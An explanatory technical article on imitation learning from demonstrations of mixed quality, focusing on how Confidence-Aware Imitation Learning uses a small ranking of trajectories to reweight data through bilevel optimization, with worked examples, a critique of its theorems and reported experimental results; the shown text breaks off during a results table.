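# Learning from a few trajectory rankings: how small comparison sets steer an imitation learner away from poor demonstrations

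## Poor demonstrations, rankings and how a learner can use them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a person or another program performing it. The recordings might show someone operating a robot arm or driving a car. The approach suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to put into a formula. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces it to the late 1980s, and one of its first applications was a system that turned a car's sensor readings into driving commands.

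Most imitation methods assume that the people in the recordings perform the task well. Often they don't, and a program that copies them also copies their mistakes. One correction that takes little effort is to have someone rank a few whole runs from best to worst, then use that ranking to decide which recordings to train on and how much weight to give each.

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is what the driver does in that state, and a policy is a rule that picks actions for states. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one complete run. A demonstration is a trajectory, good or bad, that the learner receives as training data. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, which measures how well the run went at the task and is not given to the learner.

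### Copying the action, or inferring the goal

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. It minimizes the average of −log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. A recorded action with probability 0.9 contributes a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.1 contributes 2.3. The known weakness is drift, in which a small error puts the policy in a state that no demonstrator visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes more errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs, and attributes the difference to whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up.

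Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2000, infers a reward function that would explain the recorded demonstrations, then trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as possible. Adversarial methods do both steps at once. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016), a discriminator network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. A later variant, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), structures the discriminator so that researchers can extract a reward function from it.

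Inferring the demonstrator's goal usually doesn't help a learner outperform a poor demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that the standard algorithms search for a reward under which the demonstrations look near-optimal. If the demonstrations are poor, poor behaviour scores well under that reward. In the extreme, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal.

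### Ten drivers and three stop signs

In an example with ten recorded drives along a road with three stop signs, four drivers stop at every sign and earn a return of 100, while six roll through every sign and earn 20. The average return is 52.

The ten cars approach each sign in the same way, so the learner has ten recorded actions for one state, four "stop" and six "roll". The policy with the lowest cloning loss stops with probability 0.4. If each sign contributes equally to the return, this policy averages 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, the same as the drivers. If a drive counts only when the car stops at all three signs, the policy does much worse than the drivers because it chooses independently at each sign. It succeeds in 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its drives, compared with 40% for the drivers.

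Multiplying the loss on the six careless drives by 0.1 gives the careful drivers 4 of the 4.6 units of weight. With no new recordings, the policy then stops 87% of the time, gets through all three signs on 66% of drives, and earns an average return of about 90.

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) show in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* that the cloning loss is a sum over the distinct behaviours in a dataset, with each behaviour's mismatch weighted by its share of the data. Weighting every recorded state-action pair equally therefore favours whichever behaviour fills most of the dataset. Because that share is counted in steps, slow demonstrators get extra influence. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using a simulated task where people steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. The inexperienced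 operators' runs were 1.93 times as long as the experienced operators' runs, so they supplied 66% of the training sequences in a set with equal numbers of runs from each group.

Guo and colleagues also trained policies on demonstrations from real operators. With 100 demonstrations and a 25-second limit, policies that learned from the two operators labelled "Better" succeeded 55% of the time, against 35% for the two labelled "Worse". With a 100-second limit, the figures were 57% and 52%, and policies trained on an even mix of the two groups succeeded 47% of the time, less than with either group alone. The average of the demonstrators is therefore a decent first guess at how a policy will perform, but it can be too high. The gap between the groups mostly closed with more time, so most of the difference on this task was speed. On a second task, moving a can, most of the gap remained under the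 longer limit. Anyone ranking runs has to decide whether to count slowness as a fault.

Adversarial learners have the same problem. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, trained AIRL on a simulated four-legged robot using only suboptimal demonstrations. The policy's return rose early, then fell, and they report that it settled at the average return of all the demonstrations.

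### What a judge can supply

To give careful drivers more weight, someone has to distinguish them from careless ones. The possible signals for this differ in how much work they take to provide and in what information they contain.

| Signal | The judge's work | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Measured return | Write the task's reward as a formula and compute it for each run | Order, size of every gap, absolute quality |
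| Confidence score | Put a number on each run, or on each step | The same, if the judge's numbers are consistent |
| Success or failure | Check each run against a fixed standard | Absolute quality in one bit per run; no order within either group |
| Full ranking of m runs | Put all m runs in order | Order only, equivalent to m(m−1)/2 comparisons |
| Single comparison | Pick the better of two runs | One bit |

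This order of feedback types is rough, since a success label usually takes less work than a long ranking and records whether a run succeeded, which a ranking does not. A ranking contains less information than its number of comparisons suggests. Five runs give ten comparisons, but if a judge ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Ten independent yes-or-no answers could come out in 1,024 ways, while five runs can be ranked in only 120.

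Zhang and colleagues prefer rankings to confidence scores because a score must also express how much better one run is than another, and because cautious and optimistic judges will score the same run differently. When they converted rankings into evenly spaced scores for two methods that need scores, both did poorly, probably because neighbouring runs in a ranking are not equally far apart in quality, though the paper does not isolate the cause. For example, runs with returns of 100, 95 and 20 would get scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, although scaling by return would give the middle run about 0.94.

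The evidence that comparisons are quick to make is mixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to compare video clips one to two seconds long, and each answer took three to five seconds on average. Whole runs take longer to watch. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant time advantage for comparisons over direct ratings on a simple image-caption task with eight participants, though the gap seems to grow on harder material. *Beyond Labels* (2026) reports that answer time rises linearly with the number of items, and more steeply when people must rank them all than when they pick one. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite an earlier study in which people found it less effort to rate runs than to compare them.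 The better argument for a ranking is that the judge doesn't have to keep a numerical scale consistent.

### What a ranking leaves out

The first thing a ranking loses is the size of the gap between returns, which matters whenever chance is involved. Suppose three outcomes rank A over B over C, and the learner must choose between a route that always gives B and one that gives A half the time and C the other half. If the returns are 100, 95 and 20, the gamble averages 60 and the safe route is better. If they are 100, 30 and 20, the gamble is better, although the ranking is the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the general result that even unlimited error-free comparisons determine only the order of returns, which is not enough to find the best policy in an environment with chance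 in it.

A ranking of whole runs also doesn't show which part of a run was good. If a careful drive that clips one kerb is ranked above a worse drive, the clip gets credit along with the good driving. Methods that need step-by-step labels therefore have to make an assumption about individual steps. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, assumes that every step of the preferred run is probably better than the matching step of the rejected one. This assumption is convenient but mostly wrong for long runs that differ in one bad moment.

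A ranking also contains no absolute standard, so the best run in a ranked set may still be a failure. Kharyal and colleagues note that a judge who sees two bad runs can call them equal but cannot report that both are bad.

Finally, a ranking gives no information about situations that no ranked run contains. If all the ranked drives took place in dry weather, their order gives no information about driving in rain. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why a method that learned its reward from their few ranked runs did badly.

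Comparisons can still rule out rewards that demonstrations cannot. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations do, because a demonstration is only shown to be better than alternatives from the same starting state, while a comparison can link any two trajectories. The proof concerns comparisons across the whole space of trajectories, and a handful covers far less, but even one unequal pair rules out the reward that is zero everywhere.

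### From an order to a probability

To train on comparisons, a learner needs a rule that connects scores to judgements. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each trajectory has a score, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the judge prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, while a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way on another scale. In reward learning, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards along the trajectory, and training adjusts the predictions to make the judge's actual choices probable. Some versions multiply the scores by a coefficient for how reliable the judge is. Christiano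 and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired contractor can get even an obvious pair wrong. This assumption lowers the 0.95 to 0.91.

In principle, the model can recover the size of the gap between two scores. If many judgements of the same pair favour A 73% of the time, the difference in score is 1. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on judges erring exactly as the formula assumes and on seeing each pair many times. With one judgement per pair, there is no frequency from which to estimate the gap. Training then improves the fit by pushing the scores further apart (doubling the difference from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88), and the final difference depends on the training settings, not on the judge.

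### Ranking as reward, ranking as filter

One way for a learner to use a ranking is to fit a reward model, a function that scores states or actions so that better trajectories get higher totals, and then optimize that reward by trial and error. Christiano and colleagues did this with hundreds to thousands of clip comparisons collected while the policy trained. T-REX, a method by Brown and colleagues, used a fixed set of ranked demonstrations and often reached more than twice the performance of the best demonstration.

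The policy can outperform its demonstrators, but it can also exploit errors in the reward model. The model has to score states that no ranked run visited, and trial and error leads the policy to whatever scores highest, including states the model scores wrongly. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting such errors. A small ranking made once, in advance, can't correct them as they appear.

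The other use of a ranking is to select or weight the training data, not to learn a reward, and the policy still learns by imitation. A wrong weight does less harm than a wrong reward because the policy still copies something a demonstrator did, even if it is the wrong demonstrator. But the demonstrations limit how well the policy can perform. Zhang and colleagues say their method needs demonstrations with something useful in them, although a policy can combine the good stretches of several mediocre runs.

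*Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) lists single state-action pairs, segments and whole trajectories as units a learner can weight. Finer weighting is not always better. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) used ten successful runs as their standard instead of a ranking. They found that selecting individual pairs kept too many grasping moments and discarded the reaching motions, and that selecting whole trajectories worked better.

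### Inner loss, outer loss, weights

The stop-sign example used a weight of 0.1 without justifying it. A learner that sets its own weights needs a basis for choosing 0.1 over 1, and the imitation loss can't provide one. If the learner chose weights to minimize that loss, it would put all the weight on the most predictable driver, who may well be the one who rolls through every stop sign.

These systems use two losses. The inner loss measures how badly the model copies the demonstrations, each counted according to its confidence weight, and training minimizes it by changing the model. The outer loss measures how badly the resulting model does on a separate check, and training minimizes it by changing the confidence weights. When the check is a ranking, the outer loss is high if the trained model scores a worse run above a better one. This is called bilevel optimization because the outer loss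 depends on the solution of the inner problem. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) uses a similar method, with a "meta loss" that improves the network that sets the weights.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a simulated arm reaches for a target. The data consisted of 200 trajectories of 50 steps, with a weight for each of the 10,000 state-action pairs. They ranked only 5% of the trajectories, or ten runs, which gives 45 comparisons that are not independent. Most of the 10,000 pairs were therefore never judged, but the rankings still affect every weight. A weight goes up when copying its pair would move the model towards the right order on the ranked runs, and down when copying it would move the model away from that order.

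## Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning: how a ranking sets the weights

Zhang and colleagues' Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (CAIL) starts from demonstrations of mixed quality and a ranking of a few of them, and trains the policy and the confidence weights together. In principle, CAIL works with any imitation algorithm, as long as a second loss can evaluate the result. Their version uses AIRL, an adversarial method whose discriminator contains a reward function. This matters because the ranking acts on the reward function, not directly on the policy.

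### A weight for every recorded action

CAIL gives each state-action pair its own weight, β. If a pair makes up 2% of the demonstrations and has a weight of 3, it counts in training as if it made up 6%. Zhang and colleagues treat the reweighted data as if a new policy had produced it, and define the ideal weights as those that give this policy the highest return.

Reweighting can't add a state-action pair that no demonstrator recorded, because that pair's share of the data is zero. Some weightings also don't match the behaviour of any possible policy. For example, if the weights keep the moments when a robot holds a bottle but drop the moments when it reaches for one, no policy could produce the weighted data, because the robot has to reach for the bottle before it can hold it. Lee and colleagues ran into a practical version of this problem when they selected individual pairs.

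The weights enter training through the discriminator, which gives every pair a number D between 0 and 1, high when the pair looks like a demonstration. Each demonstrated pair adds −β log D to the discriminator's loss, where β is the pair's weight, and each pair that the policy produces adds −log(1 − D). A demonstrated pair with D at 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss if its weight is 1, but only 0.23 if its weight is 0.1, so learning to recognize the low-weight pair hardly lowers the loss.

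The policy then trains by trial and error on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is 2.2 when D is 0.9 and −2.2 when D is 0.1. (The paper prints this as a loss to minimize, presumably a sign error, since minimizing it would train the policy to behave unlike the demonstrations.) The weights affect the policy indirectly, since a low weight on careless driving gives it a low D and therefore a low reward. The implementation also rescales the weights to average 1, which keeps the demonstrations as a group from losing their influence on the loss.

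### The loss that the ranking supplies

The learner can add up the discriminator's reward along any recorded run, with later steps discounted, to get a learned return. For each pair of ranked runs, let z be the learned return of the better run minus that of the worse run. The outer loss for that pair is

- 0 if z is above ε,
- −z if z is below −ε,
- (z − ε)² / 4ε in between.

Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001, so the middle case only rounds off the corner at zero, which their proofs require. If the better run has a learned return of 12 and the worse run 15, the loss is 3. If the returns are swapped, the loss is 0. It is also 0 if the better run has 12.001 and the worse run 12. The total loss is the sum over every pair in the ranked set.

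Unlike a Bradley–Terry loss, this loss stops pushing the scores apart once their order is right. The drawback is that a correctly ordered ranked set gives no further guidance for setting the weights.

### Three updates

Each round of training changes the model's parameters, θ, and the weights in three steps.

1. **Pseudo-update.** Copy the model and take one training step on the inner loss with the current weights: θ′ = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, β). Here μ is the model's learning rate and ∇ marks a gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest.
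2. **Weight update.** Score the ranked runs with the copy and change the weights so that the outer loss falls: β_new = β − α∇L_out(θ′), with the gradient taken with respect to β and α as the learning rate of the weights.
3. **Real update.** Throw the copy away, return to the original model and train it for one step with the new weights: θ_new = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, β_new).

Full bilevel optimization would train the model to convergence in steps 1 and 3, which requires a complete training run for every change of the weights. Zhang and colleagues instead take a single gradient step in each. They also update only the few thousand weights in the current batch, so the gradient through the pseudo-update takes little compute.

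Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) used this scheme before CAIL, in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, to train image classifiers on data with many wrong labels. A small set of correctly labelled images provided the outer loss. They estimated that the method needs about three times the computation of ordinary training. CAIL replaces the image classifier with an imitation learner and the clean labels with a ranking.

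### How one comparison reaches data that nobody ranked

The weight update requires the hypergradient, the gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights. With a single pseudo-update, it takes a few lines to derive.

Let g_i be the gradient of the inner loss on pair i before weighting. The pseudo-update is then

θ′ = θ − μ(β_1 g_1 + β_2 g_2 + … + β_n g_n).

Raising β_i by a small amount δ moves θ′ by −μδg_i. Let G be the gradient of the outer loss at θ′. A small move in θ′ changes the outer loss by the dot product of that move with G, so the outer loss changes by −μδ(g_i · G). Dividing by δ gives the hypergradient for pair i, −μ(g_i · G), and the weight update becomes

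β_i → β_i + αμ(g_i · G).

A weight therefore rises when its pair's gradient points in a similar direction to the outer gradient and falls when they point in opposite directions.

The formula applies to every pair, whether or not its run was ranked. The ranked runs produce one vector G over the discriminator's parameters, and each pair i has its own vector g_i over the same parameters, so even one comparison can change every weight. Ren and colleagues show that in a neural network the dot product of G and g_i depends on two similarities, between the inputs to each layer and between the gradients at that layer. An unranked pair therefore gains weight when the network processes it much like the good parts of the ranked runs. If a judge would tell two pairs apart but the network processes them alike, credit for one also goes to the other.

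The one-step formula approximates the exact hypergradient. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) gives the exact form as −g_i · H⁻¹G, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted inner loss. H⁻¹ accounts for how a fully retrained model would respond to the new weight, and the one-step formula replaces it with the learning rate.

Ivanova and Ablin also tested updating the model and the weights at the same time. Their training data came from two clusters, only one of which matched the test data. The exact method gave points in the matching cluster nearly equal weights and points in the other weights near zero. The joint method put almost all the weight on a few points and made worse predictions, and faster weight updates aggravated the problem. The result doesn't transfer directly to CAIL, which updates its weights by addition,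 whereas Ivanova and Ablin multiply theirs and rescale them to sum to 1. It does suggest updating the weights slowly relative to the model.

### Six runs and one comparison

A linear simplification makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Each run has one weight, and the learned reward is a weighted sum of three features: progress, wasted energy and collision. The inner loss only pushes up the scores of the demonstrations, without contrasting them with a policy. There are six demonstrations, three of them copies of the same wasteful run, C. A judge has made one comparison, ranking run A above C.

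| Run | Progress | Wasted energy | Collision | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.07 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| C (three copies) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 each |

The model starts at zero, and the pseudo-update adds up the features of all six runs. In units of the model's learning rate, this gives a reward of 2.8 for progress, 3.1 for wasted energy and 1 for collision. C therefore scores 3.1 and A scores 2.8, which is the wrong order, and C is ahead only because the six runs include three copies of it.

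The outer loss is the score of C minus the score of A, so its gradient is C's features minus A's, or (−1, 1, 0). Each run's inner gradient is the negative of its features. The dot product of the outer gradient with each inner gradient is 1 for A, 0.7 for D, 1 for E and −1 for C. The product of the two learning rates is 0.1, so each weight changes by a tenth of its dot product, as shown in the last column of the table. D is unranked but gains weight because it resembles A. The unranked copies of C also lose weight.

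The real update uses the new weights. Progress now earns 1.1 + 0.8 × 1.07 + 1.1 = 3.056 and wasted energy earns 0.1 × 1.07 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.807, so A is ahead of C. The outer loss and its gradient are then zero, so the weights stop changing.

E collides, yet it gained exactly as much weight as A because the only comparison concerned progress and wasted energy. The learned reward now gives E a score of 4.156, well above A's. A second comparison ranking A over E would correct this, since its gradient lowers E's weight and leaves the others unchanged. Using the first comparison more carefully would not help.

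The other fault is that the bad data kept most of their weight. The three copies of C had half of the total weight before the update and 45% after it, because the ranking loss requires only that A be ahead, and a small change was enough for that.

In practice the correction can go further than this. The discriminator keeps changing as the policy improves, so the ranked runs can fall out of order again, and each time the weights are corrected further. Ten ranked runs also take longer to put in order than two. Still, work on noisy labels suggests that a signal that fades early is a weakness. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same three updates for very wide networks, assuming that the network treats examples of one class as alike. In that setting, the weights of mislabelled examples fall to zero and stay there until the loss on the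 trusted set is nearly zero. Approximation errors then outweigh the signal, and those weights can rise again. The trusted-set loss shrinks gradually, which gives the weights time to reach zero, whereas CAIL's ranking loss can reach zero while the bad runs still have weights of 0.9.

Ren and colleagues instead compute the weights from zero for every batch and set any negative result to zero. In the example, their rule would give C no weight. But combined with a ranking loss, it would also give every run a weight of zero as soon as the order was right, and training would stop. CAIL keeps its weights from batch to batch, so imitation continues after that point, but it still includes the bad data.

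### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues prove two results about the updates. In the first, the outer loss never rises from one round to the next. This requires the outer loss to be smooth, with a constant L that limits how fast its gradient can change, and it requires the outer and inner gradients to be aligned:

(outer gradient after the step) · (inner gradient) ≥ C × (length of the inner gradient)²

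for some constant C, with the learning rate μ no larger than 2C/L. The condition makes sense, since a step that copies the demonstrations can improve the ranking only if the two goals agree. The proof doesn't show that they will agree. It has the learner skip the real update whenever the condition fails.

Taken literally, that rule fails whenever the ranked runs are in the right order, because the outer gradient is then zero, which makes the left side zero and violates the condition for any positive constant C. In the worked example, the learner would reject the step that puts run A ahead of run C. The three update formulas don't include this check, and a learner that applied it strictly would stop copying the demonstrations at about the point where the ranking became correct. The smoothing also limits the learning rate. The ranking loss has a smoothness constant of 1/(2ε), or 50,000, so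 if the learned returns changed one for one with the parameters, μ could be at most 0.00004 × C.

Ren and colleagues needed no alignment assumption for their version of this result. Their rule gives weight only to examples whose gradients align with the outer gradient, so the combined step aligns with it too. In CAIL, a run whose gradient points in the wrong direction still affects the step while its weight is 0.9.

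The second theorem gives a convergence rate. Over T rounds, with α proportional to 1/√T and μ proportional to 1/T, the smallest squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. This result requires the first theorem's assumptions and bounds on the first and second derivatives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that if the outer loss is convex in the weights (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one), the weights approach the ones that minimize it.

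The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a learner that never changed its weights would also satisfy it. The hypergradient contains the factor μ, and an inequality in the paper's appendix shows that its length is at most μ times a constant. If μ shrinks as 1/T, the squared length therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/T², whatever the weights are. With every constant set to 1 and 10,000 rounds, it is at most 0.00000001, far below the theorem's bound of 0.01. Under the same schedule, the weights could move by at most 0.01 over all 10,000 rounds.

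Even a convex outer loss would not guarantee that the weights minimizing it give the highest return. The outer loss in the linear example is convex, yet many sets of weights bring it to zero, including the set that rewards collisions. With a neural network, there is no reason to expect convexity. Zhang and colleagues treat the weights with the lowest outer loss as the weights with the highest return, but their theorems don't connect the two.

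### The ranking checks the reward, not the policy

In the version that Zhang and colleagues built, the outer loss depends only on the discriminator. It repeatedly scores the same few recorded trajectories with the latest learned reward, whereas in the general framework it evaluates new trajectories from the trained model. The policy's own rollouts enter the inner loss, where the discriminator contrasts them with the demonstrations, but they are never ranked.

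A zero outer loss therefore shows that the learned reward orders the ranked runs correctly. It doesn't show that the policy has learned to collect that reward, or that the reward is right in the states the policy visits. In experiments, CAIL still finished with higher returns than the seven comparison methods on all four tasks, so the check is useful in practice even though the theory doesn't explain why.

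*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* shows one way to check the policy itself. Its inner step updates the policy by weighted behavioural cloning, and its outer loss is the updated policy's cloning loss on a small set of expert demonstrations. It needs no trial and error in the environment, whereas CAIL needs a lot. However, it does need expert demonstrations, and a ranking of mediocre runs would not be enough.

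### When the outer variable is a reward

Another line of work, called bilevel reinforcement learning, also uses a preference loss in the outer problem, but it adjusts the parameters of a reward function instead of the weights of data. The inner problem is reinforcement learning, finding the policy that does best under the current reward. The outer problem is to make the reward agree with a judge's comparisons, usually by minimizing a Bradley–Terry loss.

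Unlike in CAIL, the judge compares trajectories from the current policy and has to keep working while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did.

The gradient becomes harder to compute because a change in the reward alters the loss on the present trajectories and also changes the policy, and with it the trajectories being judged. The standard formula for the second effect contains the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, calculate that for a policy network with about 2.6 million parameters, this matrix has about 7 trillion entries, far too many for their graphics card to store.

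Recent methods avoid the matrix in different ways. In *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) train one policy on the reward alone and another on the reward minus a small multiple, σ, of the outer loss. The difference between the two policies' reward gradients, divided by σ, replaces the second derivatives. A smaller σ makes this approximation more accurate but magnifies the sampling noise.

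Saxena and colleagues add a bonus for randomness in the policy. The best policy's action probabilities then follow a known formula, which they differentiate instead. In *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) return to two nearby policies but evaluate both on the same trajectories, so most of the noise cancels. Like CAIL, their method updates everything in a single loop.

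These changes reduce the number of samples needed to bring the squared outer gradient down to a target ε. That number grows roughly as 1/ε³ for the 2025 method and roughly as 1/ε² for both 2026 methods. Making the target ten times smaller therefore takes about 1,000 times as many samples with the 2025 method and about 100 times as many with the 2026 methods.

Much of the theory assumes that the policy's objective has no suboptimal points where gradient training can stop. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal construct a smooth policy that violates this assumption. They replace it with conditions on how the policy network is initialized and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Their guarantee doesn't require the judge to follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but it holds only near the initialization and for a finite set of actions. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate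 Lower-Level Responses* (2026) points out that most analyses also put no constraints on the inner policy, such as a limit on risky actions.

Like CAIL's theorems, the results don't guarantee a high true return, because a policy can have a small outer gradient and still perform poorly. We also can't use them to predict what a handful of comparisons can do, because the number of new comparisons they require grows with the desired accuracy. When Saxena and colleagues tested their method on two simulated walking and running tasks, a program that knew the true return made 500 comparisons between 50-step segments over 500,000 steps of training. Their method beat the 2025 method on both tasks, but it used far more comparisons than the 45 that come from ranking ten runs.

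Researchers also apply the idea to language models. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a reward model to pairwise human preferences while a language model trains on that reward to write positive paragraphs. The two levels can sometimes merge. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a model that gives one complete answer to a prompt and is penalized for departing from a reference model. The best policy for any reward then multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results. The reward can therefore be calculated from the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, apart from a constant for each prompt that cancels in any comparison. This removes the need for a separate reward model, so the preference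 loss applies directly to the policy.

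## Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning: what two ranked trajectories achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on four tasks, ranking ten of the 200 demonstrations for each. In a further experiment on one task, they ranked only two, which gave the learner a single comparison, and the policy did about as well as when they ranked all 200. Several explanations fit that result, and they lead to different expectations about how well such a small ranking would work on another task.

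### The tasks and the demonstrations

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two links moves its tip to a target and loses points for distance from it and for wasted energy. In Ant, a four-legged robot runs in one direction as fast as it can. In the other two tasks, one simulated and one real, a robot arm has to pick up a bottle, carry it past an obstacle and put it on a platform.

For Reacher and Ant, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning, saved four versions during training, and used the finished policy as the expert. Each of the five policies supplied 40 demonstrations, and the worst policy performed worse than random movement. For the two arm tasks, they built the demonstrations by hand, and the quality varied continuously from near-perfect runs to runs that hit the obstacle.

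The rankings came from the true return, so they contained no mistakes. A person ranking the same runs by eye would probably get some wrong, and mistakes matter more in a small ranking. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten reverses one of 45 comparisons, but swapping the runs in a ranking of two reverses the only comparison the learner has.

### Seven rival methods

Two of the baselines, GAIL and AIRL, get no information about the quality of the demonstrations and imitate all 200 equally. AIRL is the more useful comparison, because CAIL with every weight fixed at 1 would be AIRL.

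2IWIL and IC-GAIL, both from 2019, need confidence scores for part of the data, where a score is the probability that an expert produced a given state-action pair. 2IWIL first trains a classifier on the scored and unscored pairs to fill in the missing scores, then runs adversarial imitation with each pair weighted by its score. IC-GAIL works in one stage. It mixes the policy's behaviour with an estimate of the non-expert behaviour, in the proportions found in the data, and trains the policy until the mixture matches the demonstrations. Because the estimate accounts for the non-expert share of the demonstrations, the policy learns to match the expert share.

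Zhang and colleagues had a ranking but no scores, so they assigned the runs evenly spaced scores for these two methods to use. The best of the ten ranked runs got 1, the next 0.89, and so on down to 0.

The last three baselines learn a reward from a ranking. T-REX received the same ten ranked runs as CAIL. D-REX and SSRR make their own rankings by adding noise to the demonstrated behaviour and assuming that noisier runs are worse. That assumption is doubtful here, since noise may not worsen a run that was already worse than random.

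### Results with ten ranked runs

The table shows the average return of the trained policies, with the standard deviation across training runs. Higher returns are better, and the oracle is the best available policy.

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 |
| CAIL | −7.8 ± 1.5 | 3,826 ± 940 | −63 ± 51 | −34 ± 1 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 ± 3.8 | 3,474 ± 272 | −121 ± 123 | −52 ± 7 |
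| AIRL | −25.9 ± 2.3 | 3,016 ± 1,029 | −237 ± 230 | −598 ± 752 |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 ± 5.0 | 1,526 ± 748 | −350 ± 343 | −550 ± 658 |
| GAIL | −60.9 ± 3.3 | 998 ± 388 | −528 ± 452 | −533 ± 664 |
| T-REX | −66.4 ± 21.3 | −1,868 ± 318 | −1,934 ± 381 | −2,004 ± 33 |
| SSRR | −70.0 ± 14.7 | −105 ± 211 | −2,078 ± 59 | −2,154 ± 168 |
| D-REX | −78.1 ± 14.9 | −2,468 ± 135 | −1,817 ± 482 | −1,538 ± 703 |

CAIL closed 84% of the gap between AIRL and the oracle on Reacher, 46% on Ant, 86% on the simulated arm and 99% on the real one. On the arm tasks, a method loses 2,000 points for dropping the bottle or moving the obstacle, so the large differences there mostly reflect how often these accidents happened. CAIL succeeded in all 100 test trials on both arms, while AIRL succeeded in 87% of trials on the simulated arm and 33% on the real one. 2IWIL also had a high success rate but took longer detours.

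The statistical evidence for CAIL's advantage is weaker on two of the tasks. For each task, Zhang and colleagues report a one-sided test of CAIL against its "closest baseline", meaning the rival method with the highest p-value. The p-value is 0.000005 on Reacher (against T-REX) and 0.02 on the real arm (against AIRL), but 0.14 on Ant and 0.097 on the simulated arm, both against 2IWIL. T-REX is the closest baseline on Reacher, even though its average is far below 2IWIL's, because its results vary so much that the test separates it less clearly from CAIL.

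By average return, 2IWIL is the nearest rival on all four tasks. Repeating the test from the published averages and standard deviations gives CAIL a clear lead over 2IWIL on Reacher and the real arm, with p below 0.0001 on both. On Ant, CAIL's lead over plain AIRL has a p-value of about 0.04, so even the advantage over having no ranking at all is borderline there. (The appendix gives the number of training runs as both ten and five. The published p-values fit ten.)

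Zhang and colleagues also removed the expert's demonstrations from the Ant data, leaving only those from the four weaker policies. CAIL still performed best, with a p-value of 0.0067 against 2IWIL, so its advantage doesn't depend on having expert demonstrations in the data.

### From two ranked runs to two hundred

In the experiment most relevant to small rankings, Zhang and colleagues kept the same 200 Reacher demonstrations and varied how many of them were ranked.

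| Ranked runs | Comparisons | CAIL | 2IWIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −8.0 ± 2.4 | −33.5 ± 4.9 | −83.7 ± 18.6 |
| 4 | 6 | −8.7 ± 3.6 | −34.4 ± 3.2 | −85.8 ± 15.3 |
| 10 | 45 | −7.3 ± 2.0 | −23.3 ± 4.1 | −82.3 ± 10.2 |
| 20 | 190 | −8.1 ± 2.9 | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −73.2 ± 21.6 |
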